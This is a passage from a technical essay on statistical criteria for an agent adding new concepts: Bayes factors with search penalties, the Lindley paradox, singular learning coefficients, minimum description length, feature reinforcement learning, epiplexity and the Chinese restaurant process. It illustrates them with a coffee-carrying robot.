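where π(M) is the model's prior probability. Suppose half the prior goes to the smaller model and the rest is spread equally over 100 candidate variables. Each candidate then starts at odds of 1 to 100, which adds ln 100 = 4.6 nats to its price.

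| Case | Gain (nats) | BIC price | Search price | Net | Add the variable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trips, variable named in advance | 4.8 | 2.3 | 0 | +2.5 | Yes |
| 20 trips, variable named in advance | 0.65 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.85 | No |
| 100 trips, best of 100 variables | 4.8 | 2.3 | 4.6 | −2.1 | No |

The search penalty reduces the risk of adding a variable that fits only by chance. If all 100 variables were useless and independent, at least one would improve the fit by more than the BIC penalty about 96 per cent of the time. Adding the search penalty of 4.6 nats reduces that to about 2 per cent.

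The search penalty applies only once, while a real effect keeps adding evidence. At the same error rates, 150 trips would produce 6 errors with empty cups and 24 with full ones. The gain would then be 7.14 nats against a total penalty of 7.11, so fifty more trips would be just enough to justify adding the variable.

### From odds to a decision

The calculations so far add the variable whenever it is more probable than not. That is the right rule only if both mistakes are equally costly. Let F be the cost of acquiring a false concept and M the cost of missing a real one. The expected cost of expanding is F times the probability of the smaller model, and the expected cost of not expanding is M times the probability of the larger one. The agent should therefore expand when

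posterior odds of the larger model > F / M

Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, argues that people test a hypothesis because the answer will affect what they do, so the losses from a wrong answer should set the boundary between accepting and rejecting it. The usual boundary, a Bayes factor of 1, amounts to assuming equal losses and even prior odds.

Suppose a false concept makes the robot take slow detours, while a missed one means spilled coffee, which the owner considers ten times worse. The threshold is then 0.1. After the search through 100 variables, the exact posterior odds for fullness are 18/100, or 0.18, so the robot should allow for fullness even though the smaller model is more probable. If the new variable could lead the robot to do something dangerous, a false concept might be five times as bad as a missed one. The threshold would then be 5, and odds of 4 to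 1 would not be enough.

### Choosing, averaging or adding on probation

An agent can average the models' predictions, weighting each by its posterior probability, instead of choosing one model. In the 20-trip case with equal prior odds, the larger model has a posterior probability of 0.41. It predicts errors on 17 per cent of trips with an empty cup and 33 per cent with a full one, while the smaller model predicts 23 per cent for both. The weighted averages are 20 and 27 per cent. Using only the smaller model would discard the predicted difference between empty and full cups.

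Averaging takes much more computation as candidate variables are added. If each of 100 variables can be in or out of the model, there are 2¹⁰⁰ models to average over, or about 10³⁰. Averaging also doesn't answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to install a sensor that measures how full the cup is.

A compromise is to add the variable provisionally, keep running the old model alongside the new one, and remove the variable if it does not prove useful. This works well when missing a real concept does a lot of harm and adding a false one does little in the short run. But evidence for a real variable builds up much faster than evidence against a useless one. At the error rates above, a real variable gains about 0.048 nats per trip, so by BIC's approximation it reaches odds of 100 to 1 after about 150 trips. Evidence against a useless variable grows only as ½ log n and takes about 27,000 trips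 on average to reach 100 to 1. An agent that prunes only when it is nearly certain will therefore keep useless concepts for a long time. Pruning at 10 to 1 takes about 270 trips, but it will remove more variables that have small real effects.

### How much the prior matters

The most common objection to Bayes factors is that they depend on the prior for the new parameter, even with a great deal of data. The statistician Dennis Lindley made the problem famous in 1957. Suppose the robot has n residuals with a standard deviation of 1, and their average is t standard errors from zero. The smaller model says the true average is zero. The larger one gives it a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1. Robert gives the Bayes factor in favour of the smaller model:

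B = √(1 + n) × exp(−n t² / (2(1 + n)))

With t = 1.96 and n = 16,818, an ordinary significance test rejects at the 5 per cent level the hypothesis that the parameter is zero. But the Bayes factor is 19 to 1 in favour of that hypothesis, so an agent that began with even odds should be 95 per cent sure that the parameter is zero.

Widening the prior on a new parameter favors the smaller model, as does adding data at a fixed t. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) shows that the Bayes factor for the smaller model grows in proportion to the prior's width. Making the prior ten times wider in order to be open-minded therefore makes the new parameter ten times harder to accept. For any given set of data, a wide enough prior would prevent the parameter from being accepted.

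Robert does not consider this a paradox. If the true average differs from zero, t grows with n, and both methods eventually reject the smaller model. If t stays at 1.96 as n increases, the effect must be shrinking, and at n = 16,818 the average residual is only 0.015. As for the wide prior, Robert argues that someone who is completely undecided about a new parameter's value has no basis for choosing the model that contains it.

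Another response is to choose a prior that suits effects of any size. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) uses a scale-invariant prior, which gives equal probability to each order of magnitude within a range. For a given t, the Bayes factor then stays constant as n grows, until the estimated effect falls below that range. This delays the problem, but someone still has to choose the range.

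In the 100-trip example, the prior on the error rates matters less than the number of variables the robot tried. If both models rule out error rates above one half, the Bayes factor for fullness roughly doubles from 18. Trying 100 variables instead of one changes the odds by a factor of 100. The prior on the new parameter matters more when an agent has little idea how large a new concept's effect might be.

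### Whether the better-supported model predicts better

Lotfi and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies even when the prior is reasonable. The marginal likelihood measures how well a model predicted the data starting from its prior, not how well it will predict new data after learning from those it has seen.

Suppose the owner really pushes on 20 per cent of trips. One model fixes the chance at 30 per cent, and another allows any chance from 0 to 1. After 50 trips with ten pushes, the fixed model has twice the marginal likelihood of the flexible one, even though the flexible model now predicts a push on 21 per cent of future trips, which is closer to the true rate than the fixed model's 30 per cent. The marginal likelihood is the product of the probabilities a model assigns to each observation given the earlier ones, so the flexible model's poor predictions on the first few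 trips still lower its marginal likelihood.

Lotfi and colleagues suggest dropping those early terms, which gives the conditional marginal likelihood. If five of the ten pushes came in the first 25 trips and the robot scores the models on only the remaining 25, the flexible model leads by 1.4 to 1. They found that this measure matched trained neural networks' performance on new data better than the ordinary marginal likelihood did, which could even be negatively correlated with that performance. The problem arises partly because researchers can only approximate the marginal likelihood of large networks, and a common method uses only one of the posterior's many peaks.

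The marginal likelihood can also overfit. Lotfi and colleagues let a small neural network set the baseline of a statistical model and trained the network to maximise the marginal likelihood. The model made confident but poor predictions away from its training data. They warn that the marginal likelihood's link with Occam's razor can make it seem safe to keep widening the search for better models.

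In the 100-trip example, a variable that marked exactly the 20 trips with errors would raise the log-likelihood by 50 nats, the most any variable could achieve, but it would not help the robot predict the next trip. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to mark 100 trips, so a robot that considered them all equally likely would subtract a penalty of 69 nats for choosing one. The complexity penalty protects against this kind of false concept only if the agent counts every alternative it was willing to consider. The conditional version doesn't solve the problem either, because an agent that tries enough models can also overfit the later observations.

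### When the number of parameters is misleading

BIC assumes that every parameter affects the predictions. This assumption fails when the larger model adds a new category. Suppose the robot measures the force of each push and considers whether there are two kinds of trip, each with its own average force. Its larger model is a mixture of two normal distributions with a known variance, so it has three parameters: the two averages and the share of trips of the first kind. If there is really only one kind of trip, many settings of these parameters describe the forces equally well. The two averages can be equal, so the share has no effect, or one kind can have a share of zero, so its average has no effect.

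Statisticians call such a model singular. Drton and Plummer simulated 200 data sets at each of six sample sizes from 50 to 100 and calculated this model's marginal likelihood. When the data came from a genuine mixture, the penalty grew as about 1.49 log n, close to the 3/2 in BIC. When the data came from a single normal distribution, it grew as only 0.81 log n; the theoretical value is 3/4.

For 100 observations from a single normal distribution, BIC penalizes the unnecessary second category by 4.6 nats, or odds of 100 to 1 against it. The correct rate of growth gives a penalty of about 1.2 nats, or roughly 3 to 1. BIC reaches the right decision but greatly overstates the evidence, so an agent that used it to weigh the risk of missing a category would be far too confident that no second category existed. Drton and Plummer note that BIC is still consistent in many singular problems and remains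 a leading method for choosing the number of categories.

The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to find the correct penalty. It replaces k/2 with a learning coefficient, λ:

log p(D | M) ≈ log p(D | θ̂, M) − λ log n

For an ordinary model, λ is k/2, and for a singular one it is usually smaller. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, explain λ using the set of parameter values whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of this set shrinks roughly as ε^λ.

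Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, each between −1 and 1. If the loss is a² + b², only 0.008 per cent of the parameter square has a loss below ε = 0.0001, and reducing ε by a factor of 100 reduces that area by the same factor. The learning coefficient λ is then 1, or k/2. If the loss is instead (ab)², only the product of the parameters matters, and the loss is zero along both axes. Then 5.6 per cent of the square has a loss below 0.0001, and reducing ε by a factor of 100 reduces the area by a factor of only 7. In this case λ is 1/2, and the log marginal likelihood has a further correction that grows as log log n.

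Neural networks multiply many weights together, so they are singular in much the same way. Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026) explain in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* that a Bayesian average over the network's parameters has an expected error of about λ/n, where λ is the same coefficient and n is the number of observations. A network with millions of redundant weights may therefore learn from far fewer observations than its size suggests.

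But λ depends on the true distribution, which the agent is trying to discover. Drton and Plummer's singular BIC addresses this by averaging the penalties that would apply under different possible truths, with weights that depend on the data. It requires values of λ, which mathematicians have worked out only for certain families of models. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) adds upper bounds for one more family.

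### Estimating the learning coefficient

Watanabe also found a way to estimate the penalty without working out the geometry. The method raises the likelihood to the power β = 1/log n, which weakens the influence of the data, and then averages the loss over the resulting posterior. This average exceeds the minimum loss by about λ log n. *Differentiable Causal Discovery for Singular Linear Models under Confounding* (2026) uses the method to choose between causal models.

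Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, turned this into an estimator for large neural networks. It explores the parameters around a trained network w₀ and calculates

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of nearby parameters − loss at w₀)

where the loss is the average surprisal per observation. With n = 10,000, β is about 0.109. If the nearby parameters have an average total surprisal 46 nats above that of the trained network, the estimate is 46 × 0.109, or about 5.

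The hard part is sampling the nearby parameters correctly. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five sampling algorithms on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters, whose true coefficients are known. Algorithms that adapted their step size to each parameter were accurate over a wider range of settings than the standard method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). The one they recommend fails visibly when its steps are too large, whereas SGLD can return a plausible but wrong number. No one has yet proved that any of these methods converges on such networks.

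Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) provide another test in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*. Their algorithm calculates the exact learning coefficient for two-parameter models whose loss has an equivalent polynomial form. They applied it to small networks that use the same two parameters in every layer and compared the results with SGLD estimates.

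| Layers | BIC's value (k/2) | Exact coefficient | SGLD estimate | Error of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

The estimates were too low every time, but for most of these networks they were still much closer to the true value than k/2 was. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used one fixed group of settings, and better tuning might reduce the errors.

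Ferry and colleagues studied low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts a trained network by adding a small set of new weights and leaving the old ones fixed. Earlier methods that sample at several values of β assume that the average loss is linear in 1/β. Ferry and colleagues fit a curve instead, which makes the estimated coefficient less sensitive to the chosen values. In one experiment, they used 500 examples to adapt a digit-reading network to rotated images. LoRA added 384 weights to a layer with 24 inputs and 24 outputs, so BIC would set the coefficient at 192. The standard formula for low-rank models gives 160, and the estimates were far lower than that. They also varied between layers, because the fixed weights determine which changes to the new weights affect the network's output. The right penalty for a given number of added parameters can therefore depend on where they are added.

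These methods are not yet precise enough to decide whether a large network needs one more concept. If the coefficient is about 100 and the estimate is off by 10 per cent, the penalty with 500 observations is wrong by 10 × ln 500, or 62 nats. In the robot's 100-trip example, a difference of about 2 nats decided the outcome. Estimates for two similar networks may err in the same direction, so some of the error may cancel when they are compared. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that the adaptive algorithms were also better at ranking networks by their coefficients, and for many uses the ranking matters more than the exact values.

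## Description length as a test for new concepts

The penalties so far approximate a marginal likelihood, which needs a prior for every parameter. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, instead measures a concept by the number of bits needed to store it. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, equates learning with compression, because any regularity in a data set can be used to shorten the data's description. On this view, a new concept is worth adding when stating it takes fewer bits than it saves in describing the data.

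### The two-part code

Grünwald compares three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, so a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s but no other pattern. It compresses to about 7,200 bits, because a bit that is 0 with probability 0.8 has an average surprisal of 0.72 bits.

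This last figure relies on a general link between probability and storage. For any probability distribution, there is a code that spends about −log₂ p bits on an outcome of probability p. The length of the data, once the receiver knows the hypothesis, is therefore their total surprisal. The two-part code picks the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(D | H) the number needed to state the data with its help.

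The robot mispredicted the owner on 20 of 100 trips, 4 times with an empty cup and 16 times with a full one. Suppose it has to send the record of its errors to a receiver who already knows which cups were full. It can state the number of errors and then which of the possible arrangements occurred. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to place 20 errors among 100 trips, so specifying the arrangement takes 68.86 bits. If the robot uses fullness, it states separate error counts for empty and full cups, which leaves fewer arrangements to choose from.

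| Part of the message | Bits without fullness | Bits with fullness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of errors | 6.66 | 11.34 |
| Which trips had them | 68.86 | 59.98 |
| Total | 75.52 | 71.32 |

Using fullness adds 4.7 bits to the description and removes 8.9, a net saving of 4.2 bits. Since 2^4.2 is about 18, this matches the exact Bayes factor of 18 to 1 for these trips. The match is exact because the code uses the same number of bits for every error count, just as a uniform prior over error rates makes every count equally probable.

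If the robot found fullness by searching through 100 variables, the message also has to identify the variable. This takes 6.6 bits, which equals the earlier search penalty of 4.6 nats. For models with several variables, Grünwald and Roos describe a code that first gives the number of variables and then identifies them. A second variable would add 5.6 bits. Grünwald and Roos point out that an agent can use this code without believing that only a few variables matter. It may just hope that a few are enough for reasonable predictions.

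### Normalized maximum likelihood

The weak point of the two-part code is L(H). Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can have a short description in one code and a long one in another, which makes the choice of hypothesis somewhat arbitrary. A robot with a built-in symbol for "full" can state the new rule in fewer bits than one that has to define fullness from weight and volume. The shortest programs for the same data in two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a constant, however long the data are. But with 100 trips and a gain of 4 bits, even a small constant can change which hypothesis is chosen.

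Later versions of MDL avoid a separate code for the hypothesis. They give each model M a single distribution over all the data sets that could have occurred. The standard choice is the normalized maximum likelihood (NML) distribution:

p_NML(D | M) = p(D | θ̂(D)) / Σ p(D′ | θ̂(D′))

The numerator is the probability of the actual data under the parameter value θ̂(D) that fits them best. The sum runs over every possible data set D′, each with its own best fit. Taking logarithms gives the description length

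−log p(D | θ̂(D)) + COMP(M)

where the complexity COMP(M) is the logarithm of the sum.

With two trips, for example, a model that allows any error rate can give a probability of 1 to a record of two errors or to a record of none. Its best fit to either mixed record is an error rate of one half, which gives a probability of 1/4. The four probabilities sum to 1 + 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 2.5, so the complexity is log₂ 2.5, or about 1.3 bits. A model with a fixed error rate has a sum of 1, so its complexity is zero. The complexity therefore depends on how many different records a model could have fitted well, including those that never occurred.

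Over 100 trips, a model with a single adjustable error rate has a complexity of 3.7 bits, and a model with separate rates for 50 empty and 50 full cups has a complexity of 6.5 bits. Including fullness therefore adds 2.8 bits of complexity, but it improves the best fit by 6.9 bits. The net gain is 4.1 bits, or odds of about 17 to 1 in favor of including fullness, which is close to the Bayes factor and somewhat higher than BIC's 12 to 1.

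Grünwald and Roos justify NML on the grounds that it minimizes the largest possible regret, which is the number of bits a code uses beyond what the best-fitting parameter value would have needed in hindsight. Over 100 trips, NML's regret is 3.7 bits however many errors occur, whereas the code that specifies a count and then an arrangement has a regret of 3.3 bits with 20 errors but 6.7 with none. Boullé, Clérot and Hue (2016), in *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions (Extended version)*, still suggest that a count-and-arrangement code may work better in practice for such data, partly because it compressed better in their comparisons.

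Regret also has an interpretation in terms of learning. Like the marginal likelihood, a code of this kind is equivalent to a strategy for predicting one observation at a time. For example, after m trips with m₁ errors, the robot could predict an error on the next trip with probability

(m₁ + ½) / (m + 1)

The agent's regret is the extra surprisal it incurs on the early trips, before it has learned the error rate. Grünwald and Roos show that for well-behaved models, the regret of all the standard codes grows as ½ log n per parameter, the same rate as BIC's penalty. The penalty for a new concept is therefore roughly the extra surprisal the agent incurs while learning to use it.

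### The luckiness function

The complexity of many models is infinite. Suppose the robot has 100 residuals with a standard deviation of 1 and considers a model in which their true average can differ from zero. The complexity is 3.2 bits if the average is restricted to between −1 and 1, 6.3 bits if it is restricted to between −10 and 10, and infinite if it is unrestricted. Grünwald and Roos find such restrictions unsatisfactory because it is unclear where to put the boundaries.

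They prefer to weight the parameter values by a luckiness function v(θ), which is never negative:

p_v(D | M) = max_θ p(D | θ) v(θ) / Σ max_θ p(D′ | θ) v(θ)

An agent that gives small averages a large v will need fewer bits if the true average is small. If the true average is large, the agent will need more data before it accepts the new parameter.

Grünwald and Roos compare choosing the luckiness function v to choosing a prior, and acknowledge that the choice is often partly subjective. They stress that, unlike a prior, a luckiness function need not add up to a finite total, and that a high value can mean a hypothesis would be useful, not that it is probably true. By default, they use a constant v when the complexity stays finite. When it doesn't, they set aside the first few observations and use them to choose v, much as Lotfi and colleagues drop the first terms of the marginal likelihood.

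Luckiness functions do not solve the problem Lindley raised, because widening the range of likely values makes a new parameter harder to accept, just as widening a prior does.

### Keeping the distinctions that predict reward

A robot that carries coffee could compress its camera images by learning the pattern on the wallpaper, but that concept would not help it carry coffee. *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (Hutter, 2009) therefore measures how well a concept helps to compress rewards rather than raw observations. The idea first appeared in *Feature Markov Decision Processes* (2008).

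The agent in this framework has a history of observations, actions and rewards. A map Φ assigns each history to one of a finite number of states, and the agent ignores any difference between histories that share a state. The map is in effect the agent's ontology. Hutter wants the states to form a Markov decision process, in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, because good methods exist for choosing actions in such processes. The cost of a map is

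Cost(Φ) = CL(states | actions) + CL(rewards | states, actions) + CL(Φ)

where CL is code length. The last term, the length of the map itself, can be dropped when the agent considers only a small class of simple maps.

If the map has only one state, describing the sequence of states takes no bits, but the states don't help predict the rewards. If every history has its own state, no state recurs, so the agent cannot learn from experience. Hutter argues that the map between these extremes that gives the shortest total description of states and rewards keeps "all and only relevant information for predicting rewards".

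In Hutter's worked example, the agent observes a fair coin flip at each step, recorded as 0 or 1. The reward is twice the previous flip plus the current one, so it can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Each candidate map keeps the last k flips. The table gives Hutter's formulas for description length, with logarithms to base 2, and the resulting values in bits. The formulas leave out small constant terms, so the values at 20 steps are rough.

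| Flips remembered | Cost after n steps | n = 20 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2n + 1.5 log n | 46 | 210 | 2,015 |
| 1 | 2n + 4 log(n/2) | 53 | 223 | 2,036 |
| 2 | n + 12 log(n/4) | 48 | 156 | 1,096 |
| 3 | n + 40 log(n/8) | 73 | 246 | 1,279 |

Without memory, the agent sees four equally common rewards, which take 2 bits per step to encode. With two flips in memory it can work out the reward exactly, so it needs only 1 bit per step, for the new flip that enters the state. The logarithmic terms are the extra bits needed to learn the probabilities. After 20 steps they still outweigh the benefit of memory, but from about 25 steps onwards the agent should remember two flips. Remembering a third never helps, because it adds parameters without improving the predictions.

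Remembering just one flip is worse than remembering none. It saves 1 bit per step on the rewards but adds 1 bit per step to describe the state. Hutter notes that in more realistic problems some approximate map usually gives the shortest description. Still, the example shows how an agent that adds distinctions one at a time can get stuck.

Hutter's search procedure randomly proposes to split a state or merge several. It always accepts a map that gives a shorter description, and it accepts one that gives a longer description with a probability that halves for each extra bit. An agent with no memory can only begin by splitting on the latest flip. It would accept that split about once in 6,000 attempts after 100 steps and about once in 2 million after 1,000 steps, even though the evidence for remembering two flips keeps getting stronger.

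Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) ran the first experiments with this framework in *Feature Reinforcement Learning in Practice*. To avoid getting stuck, they used parallel tempering, which runs several searches at once, some of which accept worse maps more readily. In four test domains, their agent did better than two earlier methods and was competitive with a third, MC-AIXI-CTW, which averages over all maps of a certain type up to a chosen depth. Their agent also used less time and memory than MC-AIXI-CTW, so it lost little in these tests by committing to a single ontology.

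Nguyen and colleagues had to modify the objective because, with limited data, the original penalty was often too large for the agent to reach the best map. They added two weights, one to reduce the penalty for describing states and one to reduce the penalty for parameters. Setting the second weight to 2/log n, which is 0.43 for 100 observations, reproduces AIC's penalty. The weights restore some of the freedom that a code length was supposed to remove, so an agent that adjusts them after seeing the data can make a false concept look worthwhile.

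Hutter had already expressed doubts about the criterion. The agent cares only about rewards, but the cost also includes the bits needed to describe states, which the agent itself invented. In the example, 100 of the 156 bits at n = 100 describe coin flips. Hutter expects this to penalise large sets of states too heavily and proposes an improved cost that sums over all possible state sequences, so that only the rewards need a code. But the paper ends by listing as a major open problem whether minimising the improved cost is the right criterion. Either version can also discard a distinction that matters greatly but rarely changes the reward, because keeping it saves few bits.

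### New directions from residuals

Hutter's framework scores maps but leaves open where to look for better ones. Amornbunchornvej (2025), in *Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry*, derives the best new concept directly from the errors of the old ones. Each experience is a vector u, and the agent's concepts are the directions it can represent. The residual r(u) is the part of u that is perpendicular to all of them. In the simplest version, the agent minimises

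L = Σ ‖r(u)‖² + λ × (number of dimensions)

where λ is a fixed penalty for each dimension. Adding a direction v of length 1 changes L by

λ − Σ (r(u) · v)²

The best direction is therefore the one that captures the most squared residual, or residual energy. It is the top eigenvector of Σ r(u) r(u)ᵀ, which Amornbunchornvej calls the residual covariance, and its eigenvalue is the energy it captures. The agent should add the direction if that eigenvalue exceeds λ.

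Suppose three residuals are (2, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, −1), with a total energy of 12. The matrix has 6s on its diagonal and 5s elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 11 and 1. If λ is 10, only the first eigenvalue exceeds it, so the agent adds the diagonal direction (1, 1), scaled to length 1, and leaves the remaining energy of 1 unexplained. If the residuals had the same total energy but pointed in three perpendicular directions, with an energy of 4 each, the agent would add nothing. It is therefore more likely to add a direction when the errors line up, and it never adds one in which there is no residual.

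In one of Amornbunchornvej's examples, an agent can represent only the first of three dimensions. It experiences (1, 2, 0), which leaves a residual of (0, 2, 0) with an energy of 4. If the threshold λ for adding a concept is 10, the agent does not add one. The agent then imagines the same experience twice more, which raises the total energy to 12, and it adds the concept. Amornbunchornvej calls this threshold amplification and treats it as one of two legitimate ways imagination can contribute to learning.

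Imagined copies probably should not count as new data. They contain nothing that was not in the original, and a sensible code would replace them with a short instruction to repeat it. Counting them can lead an agent to add a concept without new evidence. In the earlier 20-trip example, the BIC odds were 2.3 to 1 against adding fullness. If the robot replayed those trips until it had counted 100, the odds would be 2.6 to 1 in favour, although it had learned nothing more about its owner. In Amornbunchornvej's model, any nonzero residual will pass the threshold after enough repeats, even one caused by a single stumble.

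The agent can also use imagination to find new directions. For example, it might imagine (1, 0, 3), whose residual points along the third dimension with an energy of 9. Imagining it twice would justify adding a concept that no real experience supports. A simple fix is to use imagined experiences to find candidate directions but calculate L only from real ones.

The penalty λ is also a problem because Amornbunchornvej does not derive it from a code, and it stays the same however many experiences there are. Noise with a variance of 1 in some direction contributes an average energy of n after n experiences, so if λ is 10, the noise will pass the threshold after about ten experiences. With this objective, unstructured errors therefore lead to new concepts once there is enough data, contrary to what Amornbunchornvej argues. A complete code would also have to include each experience's position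 along the new direction, and for pure noise this would use up the bits the direction appeared to save.

The model does provide a way to generate a candidate concept with little computation, since finding the top eigenvector of the residuals is a standard calculation. Another criterion, such as NML, can then set the description-length penalty for adding it. The candidates are limited to linear combinations of whatever the agent records, and Amornbunchornvej acknowledges that a different encoding of the same experiences could produce different residuals.

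### Epiplexity and the observer's computing power

All these methods treat whatever the agent fails to compress as noise. But an agent may fail to compress data because it lacks the computing power, even when a short rule produced them. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build this limit into the two-part code. They consider only programs P that can calculate the probability of any possible data set X, and generate samples, within a time limit T. Of these, they take the program P* that minimises

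|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is the expected surprisal of the data. They then split the total in two:

epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

Epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, is the amount of structure that an observer with a given time limit can usefully learn from the data. Time-bounded entropy is the unpredictability that remains for that observer. A sequence of fair coin flips has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, since the best program assigns probability one half to each outcome of every flip. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 is low in both.

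A pseudorandom generator shows why the time limit matters. It stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that no fast algorithm can distinguish from coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. If a 256-bit seed produces a million bits of output, an observer with unlimited time could try every seed, so for that observer the sequence contains only 256 bits of uncertainty. Finzi and colleagues prove that for observers limited to polynomial time (running time that grows no faster than some power of the data's length), the sequence's entropy is nearly its full length and its epiplexity is nearly constant. The result assumes that such generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

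If the owner used a phone app with such a generator to decide when to push the robot's arm, the robot would be right to treat the pushes as noise. No amount of observation would help it predict them, although anyone who knew the seed could predict every push.

### Estimating epiplexity from loss curves

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks instead. The weights of a trained network take up far more storage than the structure it has learned, so they measure the training process. A loss curve shows the network's surprisal on each new batch of data as training goes on. The simpler of their two estimates is the area between this curve and its final level:

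|P| ≈ Σ (log 1/P_i(Z_i) − log 1/P_M(Z_i))

where Z_i is the i-th piece of training data, P_i is the network just before it trains on that piece, and P_M is the final network. Suppose the loss falls steadily from 5 to 3 bits per token (a short piece of data) over the first million tokens and then stays at 3. The area is a triangle of ½ × 2 × 1,000,000, so the estimate is a million bits. With random data the curve never falls, and with a trivial pattern it falls almost at once, so the area is small in both cases.

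The robot's regret in learning its error rate is the same kind of area. After 100 trips it is between 3 and 4 bits, which is all the structure in a single error rate.

The estimate is not rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another and does not guarantee that a program of the estimated length would run within the time limit. The rigorous alternative, requential coding, trains a student network on samples from a teacher network and adds up how far their predictions differ at each step. This gives an explicit code for the student, but it usually takes 2 to 10 times as long. The simpler estimate tends to be several times larger than the requential one, though the two rank data sets similarly.

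### What the measurements found

Finzi and colleagues first trained networks on cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and its two neighbours' values. The task was to take a random row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later.

| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
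| 15 | Periodic | Low | Low |
| 30 | Apparently random | Maximal | Almost none |
| 54 | Complex patterns that interact | Medium | High |

All three rules are deterministic and equally short to state. An observer that could run the rule for 48 steps would find no noise in any of the data. But rule 30 produced only noise for these networks, and their loss on it did not fall at all.

Another experiment used records of chess games. One network saw each game's moves followed by the final position, and another saw the final position first and had to predict the moves. The second task was harder and left more entropy, but it also had higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the second network matched the first at solving chess puzzles and was clearly better at judging which side was ahead. A higher final loss can therefore occur alongside a richer set of concepts, so an agent should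 not judge its ontology only by how much surprisal remains.

Among natural data, web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99 per cent of the information in the images was random at the level of individual pixels. Finzi and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why training on text carries over to other tasks more broadly than training on images. They also estimate that an earlier method for choosing training text, which favours sources on which the loss is falling fastest, selected text with higher epiplexity than ordinary sampling did. That method had also produced better results on later tasks. They caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a network learns, whether or not that structure is useful for a particular task.

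### Noise relative to a budget

With more computing power, an agent can usually find structure in some of what had looked like noise. In most of these experiments, epiplexity rose and time-bounded entropy fell as the computing budget grew. Whether a surprise counts as noise therefore depends on the agent's budget as well as on the world. An agent that gets a faster processor or a larger model has reason to re-examine surprises it had dismissed, even without new data.

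A larger computing budget can also make a concept unnecessary. Finzi and colleagues compared two kinds of network on rule 54, one that predicted the final row directly and one that computed the intermediate steps. On small budgets, the direct network did better, and its epiplexity rose with the budget, probably because it was learning which patterns travel along the row and what happens when they collide. Beyond a certain budget, the step-by-step network did better, and the epiplexity suddenly dropped. That network had probably learned the rule itself, which takes few bits to state but many steps to apply. An observer with enough computing power to apply the rule doesn't need the concept of travelling patterns, though the concept is useful to a weaker observer. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be rare with natural data, because simulating the underlying rules would take far too much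 computation.

Epiplexity also depends on what the observer already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, considers a risk model that learns about crises from a deterministic simulator. The model has a lot to learn if it has only the simulated prices. If someone gives it the simulator's code, the epiplexity of those prices can collapse, because the model no longer has to discover their structure. Similarly, if a household robot's owner told it in a sentence when and why the pushes happen, it could skip a search that it might never have been able to finish.

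## Priors that leave room for new categories

Under the criteria so far, the robot must propose a larger model before it can decide whether to adopt it. A Bayesian nonparametric prior makes the proposal part of ordinary updating. It gives the model an unlimited supply of categories, most of them unused, and each observation has some prior probability of belonging to an unused one. In *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models*, Gershman and Blei (2011) contrast this approach, which fits a single model that grows with the data, with comparing models of different sizes. As with Solomonoff's prior, the agent never leaves its hypothesis space, but here the calculations can be simple enough to do by hand.

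### The Chinese restaurant process

Suppose the robot sorts the owner's pushes by cause and begins with a fixed number K of possible causes. It doesn't know how common each cause is, so it gives their frequencies a Dirichlet distribution, a standard prior for proportions, with parameter α/K for each cause. If cause k accounts for m_k of the first n pushes, it accounts for the next one with probability

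(m_k + α/K) / (n + α)

It is as if each cause began with an imaginary count of α/K. As K grows, that count becomes negligible for any cause that has already occurred. But there are so many unused causes that their imaginary counts still add up to almost α. In the limit,

P(existing category k) = m_k / (n + α)

P(new category) = α / (n + α)

*Bayesian Nonparametric Models for Biomedical Data Analysis* (2017) derives the rule in this way. Statisticians call the rule the Chinese restaurant process, after imagined customers who enter a restaurant with endless tables and tend to join the fuller ones. If α, the concentration parameter, is 1 and the robot has seen nine pushes of one kind and one of another, the next push belongs to the first kind with probability 9/11, to the second with probability 1/11 and to a new kind with probability 1/11.

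The rule handles observations one at a time, but their order makes no difference. Gershman and Blei show that a grouping of n observations into K categories of sizes N₁, N₂, … has probability

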